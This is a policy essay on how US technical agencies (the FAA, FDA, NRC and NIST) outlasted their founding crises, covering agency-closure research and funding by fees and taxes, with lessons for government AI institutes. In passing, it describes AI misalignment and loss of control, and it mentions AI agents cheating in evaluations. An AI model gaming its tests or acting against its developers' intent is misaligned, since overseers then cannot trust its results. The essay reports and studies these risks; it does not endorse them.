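# How the FAA, FDA, NIST and nuclear regulators outlasted their founding crises, and what government AI institutes can learn

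## Four agencies, their founding crises and the question for AI institutes

Since 2023, several governments have set up AI institutes, whose technical staff test advanced AI systems and develop methods and standards for testing them. Most of these institutes cannot block a system's release. A major reason for creating them was concern about catastrophe, including the possibility that an AI system might act against its builders' intentions. That concern can fade even if the danger remains. What keeps a technical agency running and competent after the fear that led to its creation has gone?

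Four US agencies have records long enough to help answer this question. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) oversees civil aviation, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines may go on sale, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains the country's measurement standards. The FAA, FDA and NRC are technical regulators, meaning agencies that have legal power over a technology and rely on specialist knowledge to make decisions. Lawmakers created each of these three, or gave it its main powers, in response to a founding crisis, meaning a disaster or scandal. NIST had no founding crisis, which makes it a useful comparison.

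### Food and drugs, 1906 to 1962

Members of Congress introduced nearly 100 bills to regulate food and drugs between 1879 and 1906 before one became law. According to the FDA's *Part I*, the chapter of the agency's official history on the 1906 act, the final push came from *The Jungle*, Upton Sinclair's novel about the meat-packing industry. The Bureau of Chemistry, which enforced the Food and Drugs Act of 1906, could seize mislabelled or adulterated goods, but manufacturers did not need approval before selling a drug. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the act did not cover false claims of a cure. Congress amended it the next year to cover such claims, but officials had to prove in court that the seller meant to defraud.

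A stronger bill later sat in Congress for five years. During that time, the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee looked for a way to sell sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, as a liquid. Its chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity, because the law did not require toxicity tests. In September and October 1937, Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people, many of them children. Nearly the whole FDA field force, 239 inspectors and chemists, went after the stock, and with help from state and local officials they recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. They could seize it only as misbranded, because the word "elixir" implied alcohol and the product contained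 none. If the company had called it a "solution", Ballentine notes, the FDA would have had no authority to act.

President Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938. From then on, as the FDA's *Part II* records, a manufacturer had to prove to the agency that a new drug was safe before selling it. The FDA's *Part II: 1962 Drug Amendments* describes a weakness in this requirement: an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency intervened.

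Thalidomide tested that arrangement. In September 1960, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), the firm Richardson-Merrell applied to sell the drug, a sedative that pregnant women abroad were taking for morning sickness. The FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, was in her first month in the job. Javorsky writes in *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* that Kelsey found the evidence of safety inadequate and held to that view through dozens of visits from the company. Reports of severe birth defects began to arrive from Europe in 1961. WETA reports more than 2,500 affected babies in Germany and 17 in the United States, where some 20,000 people had taken the drug in loosely supervised trials.

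The FDA's *Part III* calls this a disaster "narrowly averted", and it was enough to get the Kefauver-Harris Amendments passed in 1962. The amendments grew out of hearings that Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding. They required manufacturers to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and patients in trials had to give informed consent. They also ended the 60-day default, so a drug could reach the market only after the FDA approved it. This was an unusual founding crisis because the agency gained powers from a harm it had mostly prevented. Regulators seldom get such clear evidence of their own usefulness, and Americans could see what Kelsey had spared them only because it had happened to families elsewhere.

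### Collisions in the air

Federal oversight of flying began at the industry's request. Aviation leaders believed the airplane could not reach its commercial potential without federal safety standards, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926 made the Commerce Department responsible for licensing pilots and certifying aircraft. Crashes then drove several rounds of reorganisation. A 1931 crash killed the football coach Knute Rockne, and a 1935 crash killed a sitting senator. In 1938 Congress created an independent aviation authority, which Roosevelt split in two in 1940.

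On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in uncrowded airspace, killing all 128 people aboard. Both crews were flying under visual flight rules, which made pilots responsible for seeing and avoiding other aircraft. According to the FAA's *Brief History*, air traffic had more than doubled since the end of the Second World War, but little had been done to reduce the risk of collision. Congress still took two years to pass a law. In the spring of 1958 there were two more collisions, each between a civil and a military aircraft. President Eisenhower asked for swift legislation soon afterwards, in June, according to the FAA's *Recognizing 67 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*, and signed the Federal Aviation Act on 23 August. The act set up an independent Federal Aviation Agency, which became the Federal Aviation Administration in 1967 when it joined the new Department of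 Transportation. Accident investigation went to a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board.

In both drugs and aviation, the expertise existed before the disaster. Inspectors, chemists and air traffic staff were already working under weaker laws, and a drug bill was already pending. The deaths led legislators to vote for stronger laws.

### A regulator that lost its public

The NRC grew out of a dispute over its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made commercial nuclear power possible and told the AEC both to encourage the industry and to regulate its safety. During the 1960s, a growing number of critics said the AEC's rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting were too lax. By 1974, according to the NRC's *Our History*, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that the two tasks belonged in different agencies. The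 energy crisis gave Congress another reason to reorganize, because it wanted to bring scattered energy research into one agency. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. The AEC's regulatory half began work as the NRC in January 1975, and the rest went to a research administration that later became part of the Department of Energy.

The NRC's founding crisis was a collapse of confidence in its predecessor, not an accident. Everyone was arguing about the possibility of a major accident at an American power reactor, but none had happened yet. Of the three regulators, the NRC began most like an AI institute.

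Four years later, on 28 March 1979, the American nuclear industry had its worst accident. About half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted, though without a major release of dangerous radiation. The NRC then put much more emphasis on operator training, emergency planning and small equipment failures that can grow into severe accidents. A 1980 reorganisation plan, summarised in the NRC's *Governing Legislation*, put the commission's chairman in charge during emergencies. The NRC remained politically vulnerable despite these changes. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), the official history of the AEC's breakup, ends in the early 1980s with the NRC surviving an effort to dismantle it.

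### Eight kinds of gallon

NIST was founded in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards because American measurement was poor, not because people had died. Eight definitions of the gallon were in use, according to NIST's *National Institute of Standards and Technology Gears Up to Celebrate Centennial*, and trade rivals such as Germany already had national laboratories. The small federal Office of Weights and Measures could not check a thermometer below zero or above 50 degrees Celsius. It had to rely on laboratories in Germany and England for many electrical instruments, according to NIST's *Founding the National Bureau of Standards*.

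Samuel Stratton, a physicist from the University of Chicago, gave up a sabbatical year to draft the case for a proper laboratory and gather endorsements from scientists and industry. Congress passed the bill by a large majority in the last hours of its session. The winning argument, which was about competitiveness, has not depended on people staying afraid.

### Regulators and a measurement institute

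The agencies' different origins correspond to different powers. The FAA certifies aircraft and airlines, licenses pilots and runs air traffic control. The FDA judges new drugs and inspects the factories that make them. The NRC licenses reactors and civilian nuclear materials, monitors operating plants and oversees waste handling. All three can refuse approval, and a firm that ignores their decisions breaks the law.

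NIST has no comparable power over the firms that use its work. The U.S. Code's *Establishment, functions, and activities* (2024) defines it as a "science, engineering, technology, and measurement laboratory". Its tasks include keeping the national standards of measurement, calibrating instruments, developing test methods and advising government and industry. In its work on cyber risks to critical infrastructure, NIST may not require anyone to use a specific product or solution, and no government agency may use the information companies share with NIST for this work to regulate them. Bruce (2026), NIST's quality manager, describes it in a letter to customers as a "non-regulatory agency" and says laboratories throughout the country can trace their results to its standards.

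A regulator's decisions bind firms that disagree with them, whereas a measurement institute has influence only to the extent that others choose to rely on its results or another authority requires them to. Most AI institutes are closer to NIST in this respect, and the American one is part of NIST.

### Quiet that did not last

All three regulators have had quiet periods, years when no prominent disaster reminded the public why the agency existed. Excluding terrorism, American scheduled airlines had no fatal accidents in 2002 or 2007. But some new event always ended these periods. Most of the nuclear entries here come from a fifty-year NRC timeline.

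- **1961:** The first series of aircraft hijackings in the United States leads the government to put armed guards on airliners.
- **1961–62:** Birth defects abroad turn thalidomide into an American political issue.
- **1975:** A worker looking for air leaks with a lit candle starts a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant. It burns for more than seven hours.
- **1979:** Three Mile Island.
- **1986:** The Chernobyl disaster in the Soviet Union prompts the NRC to strengthen emergency preparedness.
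- **2001:** After the attacks of 11 September the NRC orders more patrols and barriers at nuclear plants, and Congress gives aviation security to a new agency.
- **2002:** Leaking acid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio turns out to have corroded a pineapple-sized area of the reactor vessel's head.
- **2011:** The Fukushima accident in Japan sends the NRC back to its assumptions about floods and earthquakes.
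- **2018–19:** Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX bring the FAA's own certification work into question.
- **2025:** An airliner and an army helicopter collide near Washington.

The regulators' histories therefore show that they survived between crises, but not whether they would have survived without them. The longest gaps in the nuclear entries, from 1986 to 2001 and from 2011 to the present, are about fifteen years, so this record does not show how the NRC would have fared over forty. Renewed attention also does not always help an agency. The FAA had a smaller remit after 2001, and public scrutiny of the AEC ended in its abolition.

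### The misalignment rationale and how it could weaken

Britain and the United States announced their AI institutes in November 2023, and others followed. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a brief from the policy research group IAPS, finds that the British, American and Japanese institutes are all technical government institutions with a clear mandate on the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Their main activity is evaluation, which means testing what a system can do and how it behaves.

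The case for such bodies rests partly on misuse, such as someone using AI to help with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon, and partly on misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims or takes actions that its developers and users did not intend. The misalignment rationale is that a state needs its own AI experts because advanced systems may be misaligned, with catastrophic results. It had prominent support in 2023, when many leading researchers and company executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Javorsky notes that the British institute, now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), made loss of control one of its four original fields of testing.

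The American institute has changed its name twice. It was the AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It took its present name after an order of 29 September 2026, announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its focus as "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list omits misalignment, although CAISSI's research blog has a post on cheating in evaluations of AI agents. Official emphasis can evidently shift without any finding that the risk has gone. Misaligned behaviour by AI models is a current concern in December 2026, and any weakening of the institute's rationale is a hypothesis.

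It could weaken in two ways, which call for different responses. The first is that alignment might prove easy. Developers would find methods that reliably keep systems to their intended aims, and tests would keep confirming this as the systems grew more capable. The need for specialists in misalignment would then really shrink, and a government could reasonably move the money. An institute that kept advertising the danger would be misleading the people who pay for it, so to survive honestly it would need other work worth doing.

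If instead the public and politicians lose interest while the risk remains, perhaps because no disaster has come and other matters take their attention, the same cut would be a mistake. The institute would then need some protection for work that few people are asking for.

The three regulators are mostly relevant to the problem of fading interest. Werfelman's *80 Years of Aviation Safety* cites Boeing figures that put the fatal accident rate for commercial jets at more than 35 per million departures in 1959 and below five in 1969. Continuous work has made flying safer still, but the hazard remains if that work stops. NIST is a better guide to what work could sustain an institute if alignment proved easy, because its usefulness has never depended on a single danger.

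The two situations could look much the same from outside for years, with few incidents and falling interest. Only people able to test the systems could tell the two apart, and a government would be tempted to let those people go.

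## How long government agencies survive, and why

American agencies founded since 1946 have closed fairly often, contrary to political scientists' long-held assumption that government agencies almost never do. An AI institute therefore cannot rely on inertia to carry it through a quiet period. The measured rate of closure depends on which agencies one counts and what one calls a closure.

### Counting closures

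Herbert Kaufman made the first serious count in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976). He took the federal agencies that existed in 1923 and found that 15% had gone by 1973. His method favoured durable agencies, because it missed any that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973. He also looked only at executive departments. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) points out that many of his agencies carried out core functions of the state, which governments seldom give up.

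Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, avoided much of this bias by following agencies from their creation. He used the federal government's official manual to list 426 agencies founded between 1946 and 1997, of which 251 had closed by the end of 1997. His article gives the share as 62%, but the correct figure is 59%, as reported in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

Part of the gap between 15% and 59% comes from definitions. Lewis counted an agency as closed if the government eliminated it with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. Under the second rule, an agency could count as closed even if much of its work continued elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, a new Surface Transportation Board took over its remaining functions. CAISSI's two name changes would not count as closures,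 because it has stayed inside NIST.

Lewis then examined what affects the hazard rate, the chance that an agency closes in a given year if it has lasted until then. The rate was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created. It was about twice as high when one party held both Congress and the presidency, since an agency then had fewer defenders able to block a closure. The rate more than tripled when unified control had passed from one party to the other. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to close as those created by executive action.

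Boin and his co-authors studied a smaller group, the 63 federal bodies created during Franklin Roosevelt's first term, between 1933 and 1936. All of them came out of the same economic crisis, under the same president and a Congress that his party controlled. Sixteen still existed in 2007. Of the 63, 54% lasted no more than 12 years and 20 lasted at least 50, so few closed in between. For bodies that still existed in 2007, the averages below use their age in that year.

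| Feature at founding | Bodies with it | Mean lifespan with it (years) | Mean lifespan without it (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Created by law | 25 | 36.9 | 22.8 |
| Created by executive or departmental order | 8 | 8.5 | 31.3 |
| Led by a commission or board | 30 | 33.7 | 23.6 |
| Outside any existing agency | 27 | 35.9 | 22.8 |
| Fixed closing date or budget | 11 | 21.6 | 29.8 |

The differences by legal basis look large, but only eight bodies rested on an order alone, and the averages don't separate the effect of legal basis from that of purpose. Relief organisations, which dealt with the poverty and unemployment of the Depression, lasted 8.1 years on average. In regressions that controlled for a body's other features and for political conditions, Boin and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of creation by law or by order. With a sample of only 63, they could easily have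 missed a real effect, and Lewis found one in a group almost seven times as large. A statute probably helps, but some of its apparent benefit may come from the political support needed to pass a law.

### How politicians learn from bad news

Government AI institutes are about three years old, so it matters at what age an agency is most at risk. Anthony Downs argued in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967) that the risk is greatest at the start and then falls, because an agency's ties to the people it serves grow stronger with time. Theories of agency design imply the opposite, because a new agency has the support of the coalition that founded it. Its risk should therefore be lowest at the start and rise as that coalition breaks up.

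Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, proposed a third pattern and built a mathematical model to explain it. In the model, a politician creates an agency without knowing whether it will bungle its work or pursue policies she dislikes. She knows how often the average agency causes such trouble, but she can learn about this one only by watching it.

A legislator learns about an agency mostly through occasional bad news, because newspapers rarely report that an agency is doing well and constituents rarely write in to praise one. Carpenter and Lewis treat these bad events as a Poisson process, the standard description of rare events that occur independently at a steady average rate. If an agency has *r* bad events a year on average, the chance of exactly *k* of them in *t* years is e^(−rt)(rt)^k / k!. Suppose that a good agency fails publicly once in ten years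 on average and a poor one once in four. The good agency has a 61% chance of getting through its first five years without a public failure and the poor one has a 29% chance, so a short clean record is weak evidence of quality.

Each bad event also carries a political cost, which varies from one event to the next. Call the total cost up to age *t* Z(t), and let λ be the yearly cost of an average agency. The politician keeps track of

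S(t) = Z(t) − λt,

which measures how much worse this agency has been than the average one. S drifts down in quiet years and jumps up after a scandal or failure.

Closing the agency is expensive too. The government has to compensate staff, placate the people who relied on the agency and move its duties elsewhere, and it can hardly recreate the same agency later. The politician therefore waits until closure looks more than slightly better than continuation. She does best to close the agency when S(t) first exceeds the cost of closure plus an extra amount for the value of waiting to learn more.

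The rule produces a hazard rate that rises and then falls. A new agency has no record to judge, so its risk is close to zero. Over the next few years, the worst agencies accumulate enough failures to cross the threshold. Once most of those have gone, the remaining agencies are mainly good ones, and some will never cross it.

To test this, Carpenter and Lewis used a revised version of Lewis's data that excluded agencies meant to be temporary. Of the 398 agencies it covered, 227 had closed by the end of 1997. A simple plot of the hazard rate peaked at about five years, and their statistical models also supported a rise followed by a fall. The timing of the peak is much less certain. One model could not distinguish a peak at year two from one at year five, and others put it anywhere from five to twelve years. The article's conclusion gives twelve as the best estimate, but its abstract gives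 five. The evidence for the early rise is also weak, because the difference between the first and fifth years only just passes a 10% significance test.

The hump in the data does not prove that politicians were learning, either. Carpenter and Lewis acknowledge that the same curve would appear if an agency's founding coalition weakened for some years before the agency gained new supporters. They did not test the model's most distinctive prediction, that closures come soon after visible failures, but they give an example that fits it. Congress abolished the Federal Home Loan Bank Board in 1989, after the savings and loan crisis, and divided its regulatory duties among other bodies.

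### Five years from 2023

Britain and the United States announced their institutes in November 2023. If the risk of closure peaks at five years, the peak would come in November 2028, the month of the next American presidential election. A peak at two years would already have passed, and one at twelve years would come in 2035. One can conclude from these dates only that the institutes are still young enough for closure to be a real possibility.

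The peak also doesn't predict when an agency will close, since most agencies that reached the riskiest year survived it. The 227 closures took place over about 6,300 agency-years, an average of 3.6% a year. In one of the models, an agency in its fifth year had about twice the odds of closing as one more than twenty years old. The data may not describe a small testing body inside NIST, let alone one in London, because they cover only American federal agencies and leave out research institutions and offices too small for the government manual.

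The model also fits AI institutes poorly in a more basic way. In the model, quiet years help an agency, because each year without bad news lowers S(t). For an AI institute, quiet years may instead persuade politicians that they no longer need it. Carpenter and Lewis's model leaves this out, because its politician benefits from creating the agency and never comes to doubt its purpose. The model explains why governments close agencies that embarrass them, but it is much less useful for understanding what happens to an agency that does its job well while the problem it was set up for gets less attention.

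### Bernstein's life cycle

The political scientist Marver Bernstein did build fading attention into his account. In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) he described four stages in the life of a regulatory commission:

- **Gestation:** Demands for action build up, often over decades, until lawmakers pass a statute.
- **Youth:** The new commission is eager but inexperienced, and it faces a well-organised industry.
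- **Maturity:** The public and Congress have moved on. The commission settles into precedent and routine, and comes to see problems much as the regulated firms do.
- **Decline:** The commission grows passive, and legislators become reluctant to pay for it. This lasts until a scandal or an emergency forces reform.

The Interstate Commerce Commission, created in 1887, and the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airline fares and routes, fit the last stage quite well. Both arguably lost much of their role before Congress formally closed them.

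The wider survival data fit Bernstein's account less well. If agencies declined with age, their risk of closure should rise, but Carpenter and Lewis found that it falls after an early peak. Boin and his co-authors found that New Deal bodies led by a commission or board, the form Bernstein was writing about, faced a higher risk than other bodies in their early years and a lower one after about six and a half years. Federal drug regulation did not decline steadily with age either. It was 32 years old when Congress required proof of safety and 56 when Congress required proof of effectiveness.

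These tests mainly concern the end of Bernstein's cycle. A commission could stay in his third stage for decades, close to its industry and in no danger of closure, and the survival figures would not show it. His sequence is therefore a poor guide to when changes happen, but the mechanism in the middle of it could still operate at any age, with the public losing interest and the regulated firms becoming the group that follows the agency most consistently.

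### Two technical agencies that Congress closed

In 1995 a new Republican majority in Congress closed two bodies that resemble an AI institute more than the FDA or NRC does.

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), established in 1972, advised Congress on the technical and scientific effects of laws and proposals. It had no power over any firm. Republican leaders presented its closure as a way to cut Congress's own budget. According to Carpenter and Lewis, many Republicans also resented its expansion into subjects outside its original charter, such as health care. The Democratic majority had allowed that expansion, and once the majority changed, the office had too few defenders. Institutes that follow the common advice to stay useful by taking on new subjects may also gain new critics.

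The Bureau of Mines was far older. Congress created it in 1910 to make mining safer, and it survived major changes in the industry and the creation in 1973 of a rival agency with the same safety mission. Then Congress refused to fund it, and within three months the bureau had closed and more than 1,200 people had lost their jobs.

The Bureau of Mines was one of three science agencies in the Interior Department that Republicans had promised to close. The second, the National Biological Service, lost its independence, but most of its staff and functions moved to the third, the US Geological Survey, which carried on as it had since 1879. The same promise thus led to three different results. In terms of preserving expertise, the biologists' transfer was much closer to survival than to closure.

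Both closures also fit poorly with another of Carpenter and Lewis's findings, that agencies were safer when the federal deficit was large because closing an agency costs money in the short run. Congress closed these two during a period of deficits, and its stated reason was to save money. A small agency whose opponents have just won an election can't rely much on an average pattern.

### What four survivors cannot show

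The FAA, FDA, NIST and NRC are in this account because they lasted. That creates survivorship bias, the error of looking only at survivors and crediting whatever they have in common. All four employ technical experts and have a basis in law, but so did agencies that closed. The Office of Technology Assessment and the Bureau of Mines employed technical experts, and the Interstate Commerce Commission had a basis in law. The Bureau of Mines closed despite its safety mission and more than eighty years of history.

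Memory makes the bias worse. Lewis notes that people remember the early agencies that still exist and have forgotten others, such as the Grain Futures Administration and the US Shipping Board, so they tend to think early agencies were durable. The Civil Aeronautics Board is an example from aviation. It was one half of the federal aviation authority that Roosevelt split in 1940, and it closed in 1985, after Congress had decided to let airlines set their own fares and routes. The other half, which eventually led to the FAA, had the same origin and served the same industry, but it did work that Congress still wanted done.

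The four histories are still useful for explaining how an arrangement works, such as what a fee pays for or why a firm hands over its data. But they are not enough to judge how much the arrangement improves an agency's chances of survival, because that requires checking whether the agencies that closed had it too.

### Statutes, fixed terms and commissions

Lawmakers who fear their successors can try to insulate an agency by making it hard for later politicians to control or abolish. The simplest protection is a statute. A president acting alone can undo an executive order, but abolishing an agency established by law normally takes another law. CAISI lacks this protection, although members of Congress have proposed bills to provide it. A fixed term keeps an agency's head in office after the president who appointed them has left. A commission spreads control among several members so that an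 election does not replace them all at once, and there is often a limit on how many may come from one party.

In later work that Boin and his co-authors summarise, Lewis found that agencies with these features closed significantly less often. But in Boin and his co-authors' own New Deal results, a commission structure and independence from other agencies each raised the risk of closure at first and lowered it only later. They conclude that no combination of design features guarantees survival, and that founders might do better to give an organisation room to adapt. The four survivors fit this conclusion, since only the NRC is run by a commission, though four cases are limited evidence.

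Fixed terms and commissions were strong protection only while the law stopped a president from dismissing members at will. The Supreme Court had allowed Congress to impose that limit in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. A president could remove FTC members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026.

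The majority reasoned that because the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, the president must be able to dismiss agency heads who exercise it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the court treated three of the FTC's activities as executive: issuing binding rules, deciding cases in-house and suing in federal court. The decision formally covers only the FTC, but the president can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions without cause. The NRC writes binding rules and licenses reactors, so it would be hard to exempt.

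Some protection from removal remains. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the court let Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, keep her post while her case continues. The vote was five to four, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Accounts of the ruling differ in emphasis. The Congressional Research Service reads it as upholding the governors' protection because of the Federal Reserve's distinct history. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* calls it a narrow ruling that the government had not let Cook argue her case.

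The court left open what happens to specialised bodies such as the Tax Court, and to "inferior officers", the officials who work under an agency's head. The Congressional Research Service says the court's reasoning may also apply to the job protections of ordinary civil servants. For a technical agency, those protections could matter more than its commissioners' because civil servants do the testing.

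Congress still has other ways to protect an agency. It can require Senate approval for more posts, a minimum number of members present before a commission acts, or more than a simple majority for a decision. If seats are divided between the parties, requiring more than a simple majority would give the minority a say. Each of these tools protects an agency by making it harder for the agency to act, so they are poorly suited to a body that has to test a new AI system within weeks. The court also declined to define the limits of executive power, so it remains unclear whether Congress could protect the head of an institute that only measures and advises.

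Abolishing an agency created by law still requires another law, but this changes who can steer the agency in the meantime. A statute also doesn't oblige Congress to fund the agency it creates, and Congress stopped funding the Bureau of Mines.

### Existence and competence

All these studies measure whether an organisation exists, not how well it performs. Carpenter and Lewis considered that politicians might leave an agency open but cut its budget until it could do nothing. They set such cases aside, partly because they thought them rare and partly because formal closure often follows. Excluding these cases is sensible in a study of closures, but an AI institute should worry most about this outcome.

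Lewis's method counts the end of the AEC as a closure, although the AEC's regulatory staff carried on as the NRC. It would make the opposite error with an AI institute, counting it as a survivor if it kept its name and its place on the organisation chart after losing everyone who could test an advanced model.

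## Funding from fees, earmarked taxes and annual appropriations

An agency's source of money can matter as much as its legal basis, as the end of the Bureau of Mines illustrates. The FAA, FDA, NRC and NIST each depend on a different mix of funding. Airline passengers cover most of the FAA's budget through taxes reserved for aviation. Drug companies pay user fees to fund the FDA's work, and reactor owners do the same for the NRC. NIST relies mainly on money that Congress appropriates each fiscal year. Agencies generally need an appropriation to spend tax and fee money too, so all four depend on Congress.

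### Ticket taxes and the FAA

Congress created the Airport and Airway Trust Fund in 1970 to hold taxes on flying and pay for aviation programmes. In 2026 a passenger pays 7.5% of a domestic fare, $5.30 for each domestic flight segment and $23.40 to enter or leave the country by air, according to the FAA's *Airport and Airway Trust Fund (AATF) Fact Sheet* (2026). About 93% of the tax revenue comes from passengers, with a little from cargo and fuel taxes. Congress sets the rates by law, and the flat charges rise with inflation.

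The trust fund supplied 94% of the money in the FAA's regular accounts in fiscal 2024 and 93% in fiscal 2025. Congress also gave the FAA $5 billion in each of those years under an infrastructure law and, in 2025, another $12.5 billion for air traffic control. With that money included, the trust fund's share drops to about 75% in 2024 and 51% in 2025.

When fewer people fly, the fund takes in less. *The Airport and Airway Trust Fund (AATF)* (Tang and Elias, 2017) describes drops in revenue after the attacks of September 2001, during the SARS epidemic of 2003 and in the recession of 2008–09. The pandemic strained the fund more. In March 2020 Congress suspended most of the taxes for the rest of the year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Civil Aviation Programs* (2025). By fiscal 2022 the fund was paying only about 70% of the FAA's regular budget. General tax revenue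 filled the gap, and the regular budget grew every year from 2021 to 2025.

Airlines can also reduce the fund's revenue without losing passengers by charging separately for bags, seats or Wi-Fi, because the 7.5% ticket tax applies to the fare but generally not to these charges. Airlines collected about $7.3 billion in baggage fees in 2024. Taxing those fees at the same rate would have raised more than $545 million for the fund.

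Political deadlock has cost the fund more directly. Congress has to renew the taxes and the FAA's authority to spend them every few years, and it has missed the deadline three times since 1995. The first lapse lasted from January to August 1996 and cost about $4 billion. Another in early 1997 cost $1 billion. In 2011 the FAA lost about $400 million between 23 July and 5 August and sent nearly 4,000 employees home without pay, though controllers stayed at work. Tang and Elias note that some general revenue in the budget allows air traffic control to continue when trust fund authority lapses. The current authority runs to the end of fiscal 2028.

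A trust fund full of earmarked taxes does not protect the FAA from a government shutdown either, because most of the agency's spending needs an annual appropriation. The fund held almost $22 billion when fiscal 2026 began, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Airport and Airway Trust Fund* (2026), and the Budget Office projects that the balance will reach $64 billion by 2036. But Congress had not passed a budget for fiscal 2026, so controllers worked without pay for the 43 days of the shutdown that followed, and the FAA ordered airlines to cut flights at 40 busy airports.

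The FAA still depends on attention to secure funding for large investments. In November 2026 the administration asked Congress for $30.1 billion to modernise air traffic control. There was a nationwide ground stop the next day, and within a week the request had grown to $50.1 billion, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

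Most of the FAA's money goes to air traffic control, which employs more than 31,000 of the agency's 45,000 people. About 8,000 regulate safety. The safety inspectors share a budget account with the controllers, without whom the country's airlines would be grounded within hours. The trust fund is therefore good evidence that a country will pay steadily to keep its aircraft moving, but much weaker evidence that it would pay steadily for safety oversight alone, which is closer to what an AI institute does.

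### Drug fees in exchange for review goals

After years of complaints about slow drug approval, Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992. Companies agreed to pay fees so that the FDA could hire more reviewers, and the FDA agreed to meet targets for review speed. The law expires every five years, which lets both sides renegotiate the terms.

A company pays the FDA a fee when it applies to sell a new drug, then an annual fee for each approved product. In fiscal 2026 the application fee was about $4.7 million for a drug that needed clinical data. Since 2018 the FDA has aimed to raise 20% of this revenue from applications and 80% from annual fees, so a year with few applications has a limited effect on the total. To set the rates, the agency divides the money it needs by the number of payments it expects, as RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* describes for applications,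 so if the industry shrinks, each remaining company pays more. Fees of all kinds, including those on medical devices and generic drugs, have recently supplied nearly half of the FDA's total budget and about two-thirds of its spending on human drugs.

For a new active ingredient, the FDA aims to decide on 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of priority ones within six. Both periods begin after a 60-day check that the application is complete. If the FDA misses a goal, the drug still can't be sold without approval, whereas before Congress changed the law in 1962, a drug could go on sale by default after 60 days. The FDA can also meet the goal by turning the application down for now, with a letter that lists what is wrong.

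The law also protects the FDA's annual appropriation. The agency must spend a minimum amount of appropriated money on drug review, and it may collect drug fees only if its appropriation stays above the 1997 level, adjusted for inflation. If Congress cut the appropriation below that floor, the FDA would lose the fees too, so its budget would fall by far more than the cut itself. The rule stops Congress from shifting the whole cost to industry, but it does little to prevent gradual cuts, because the floor is well below what Congress now appropriates.

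Before each renewal, FDA staff negotiate a "commitment letter" with trade associations, setting out goals and procedures for the next five years. The current law's letter is 71 pages long, according to the Pink Sheet's *PDUFA VII's Big Commitments*. In the latest round, the industry's side included PhRMA and the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, according to RAPS's *PDUFA VIII FDA industry make significant progress toward agreement*. FDA minutes record the two sides editing the text together, with the agency accepting the industry's wording on outside assessments and the industry accepting the agency's on several other subjects. Consumer groups met with the agency separately. At the sixth meeting, in April 2026, officials presented an agreement already in draft, and the groups raised concerns about public health outcomes, transparency and access to data, according to an FDA summary (2026).

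The companies that pay the fees thus help write the agency's working rules. They can't buy an approval this way, but they can influence what the FDA spends its time on. They also have a lot of room to negotiate, at least on industrial policy as opposed to safety. During the same talks, the FDA proposed a $10 million penalty for companies that first tested a drug in humans outside the United States. The industry appears to have had it replaced with a $2 million discount for companies that ran those trials at home, according to BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026).

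The current law ends on 30 September 2027. The FDA released the proposed letter for the following five years on 14 August 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026), and Congress now has to pass a bill. An FDA official said in November that the midterm elections were unlikely to prevent renewal, as RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup* reports. Congress completed the previous renewal on 30 September 2022, the day the old law expired.

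A shutdown affects the FDA differently from an expired fee law. During a shutdown, the agency can keep reviewing applications with fees it collected earlier, but it cannot accept new applications that require a fee. Work therefore slows gradually instead of stopping on the first day.

### Faster approvals and the question of safety

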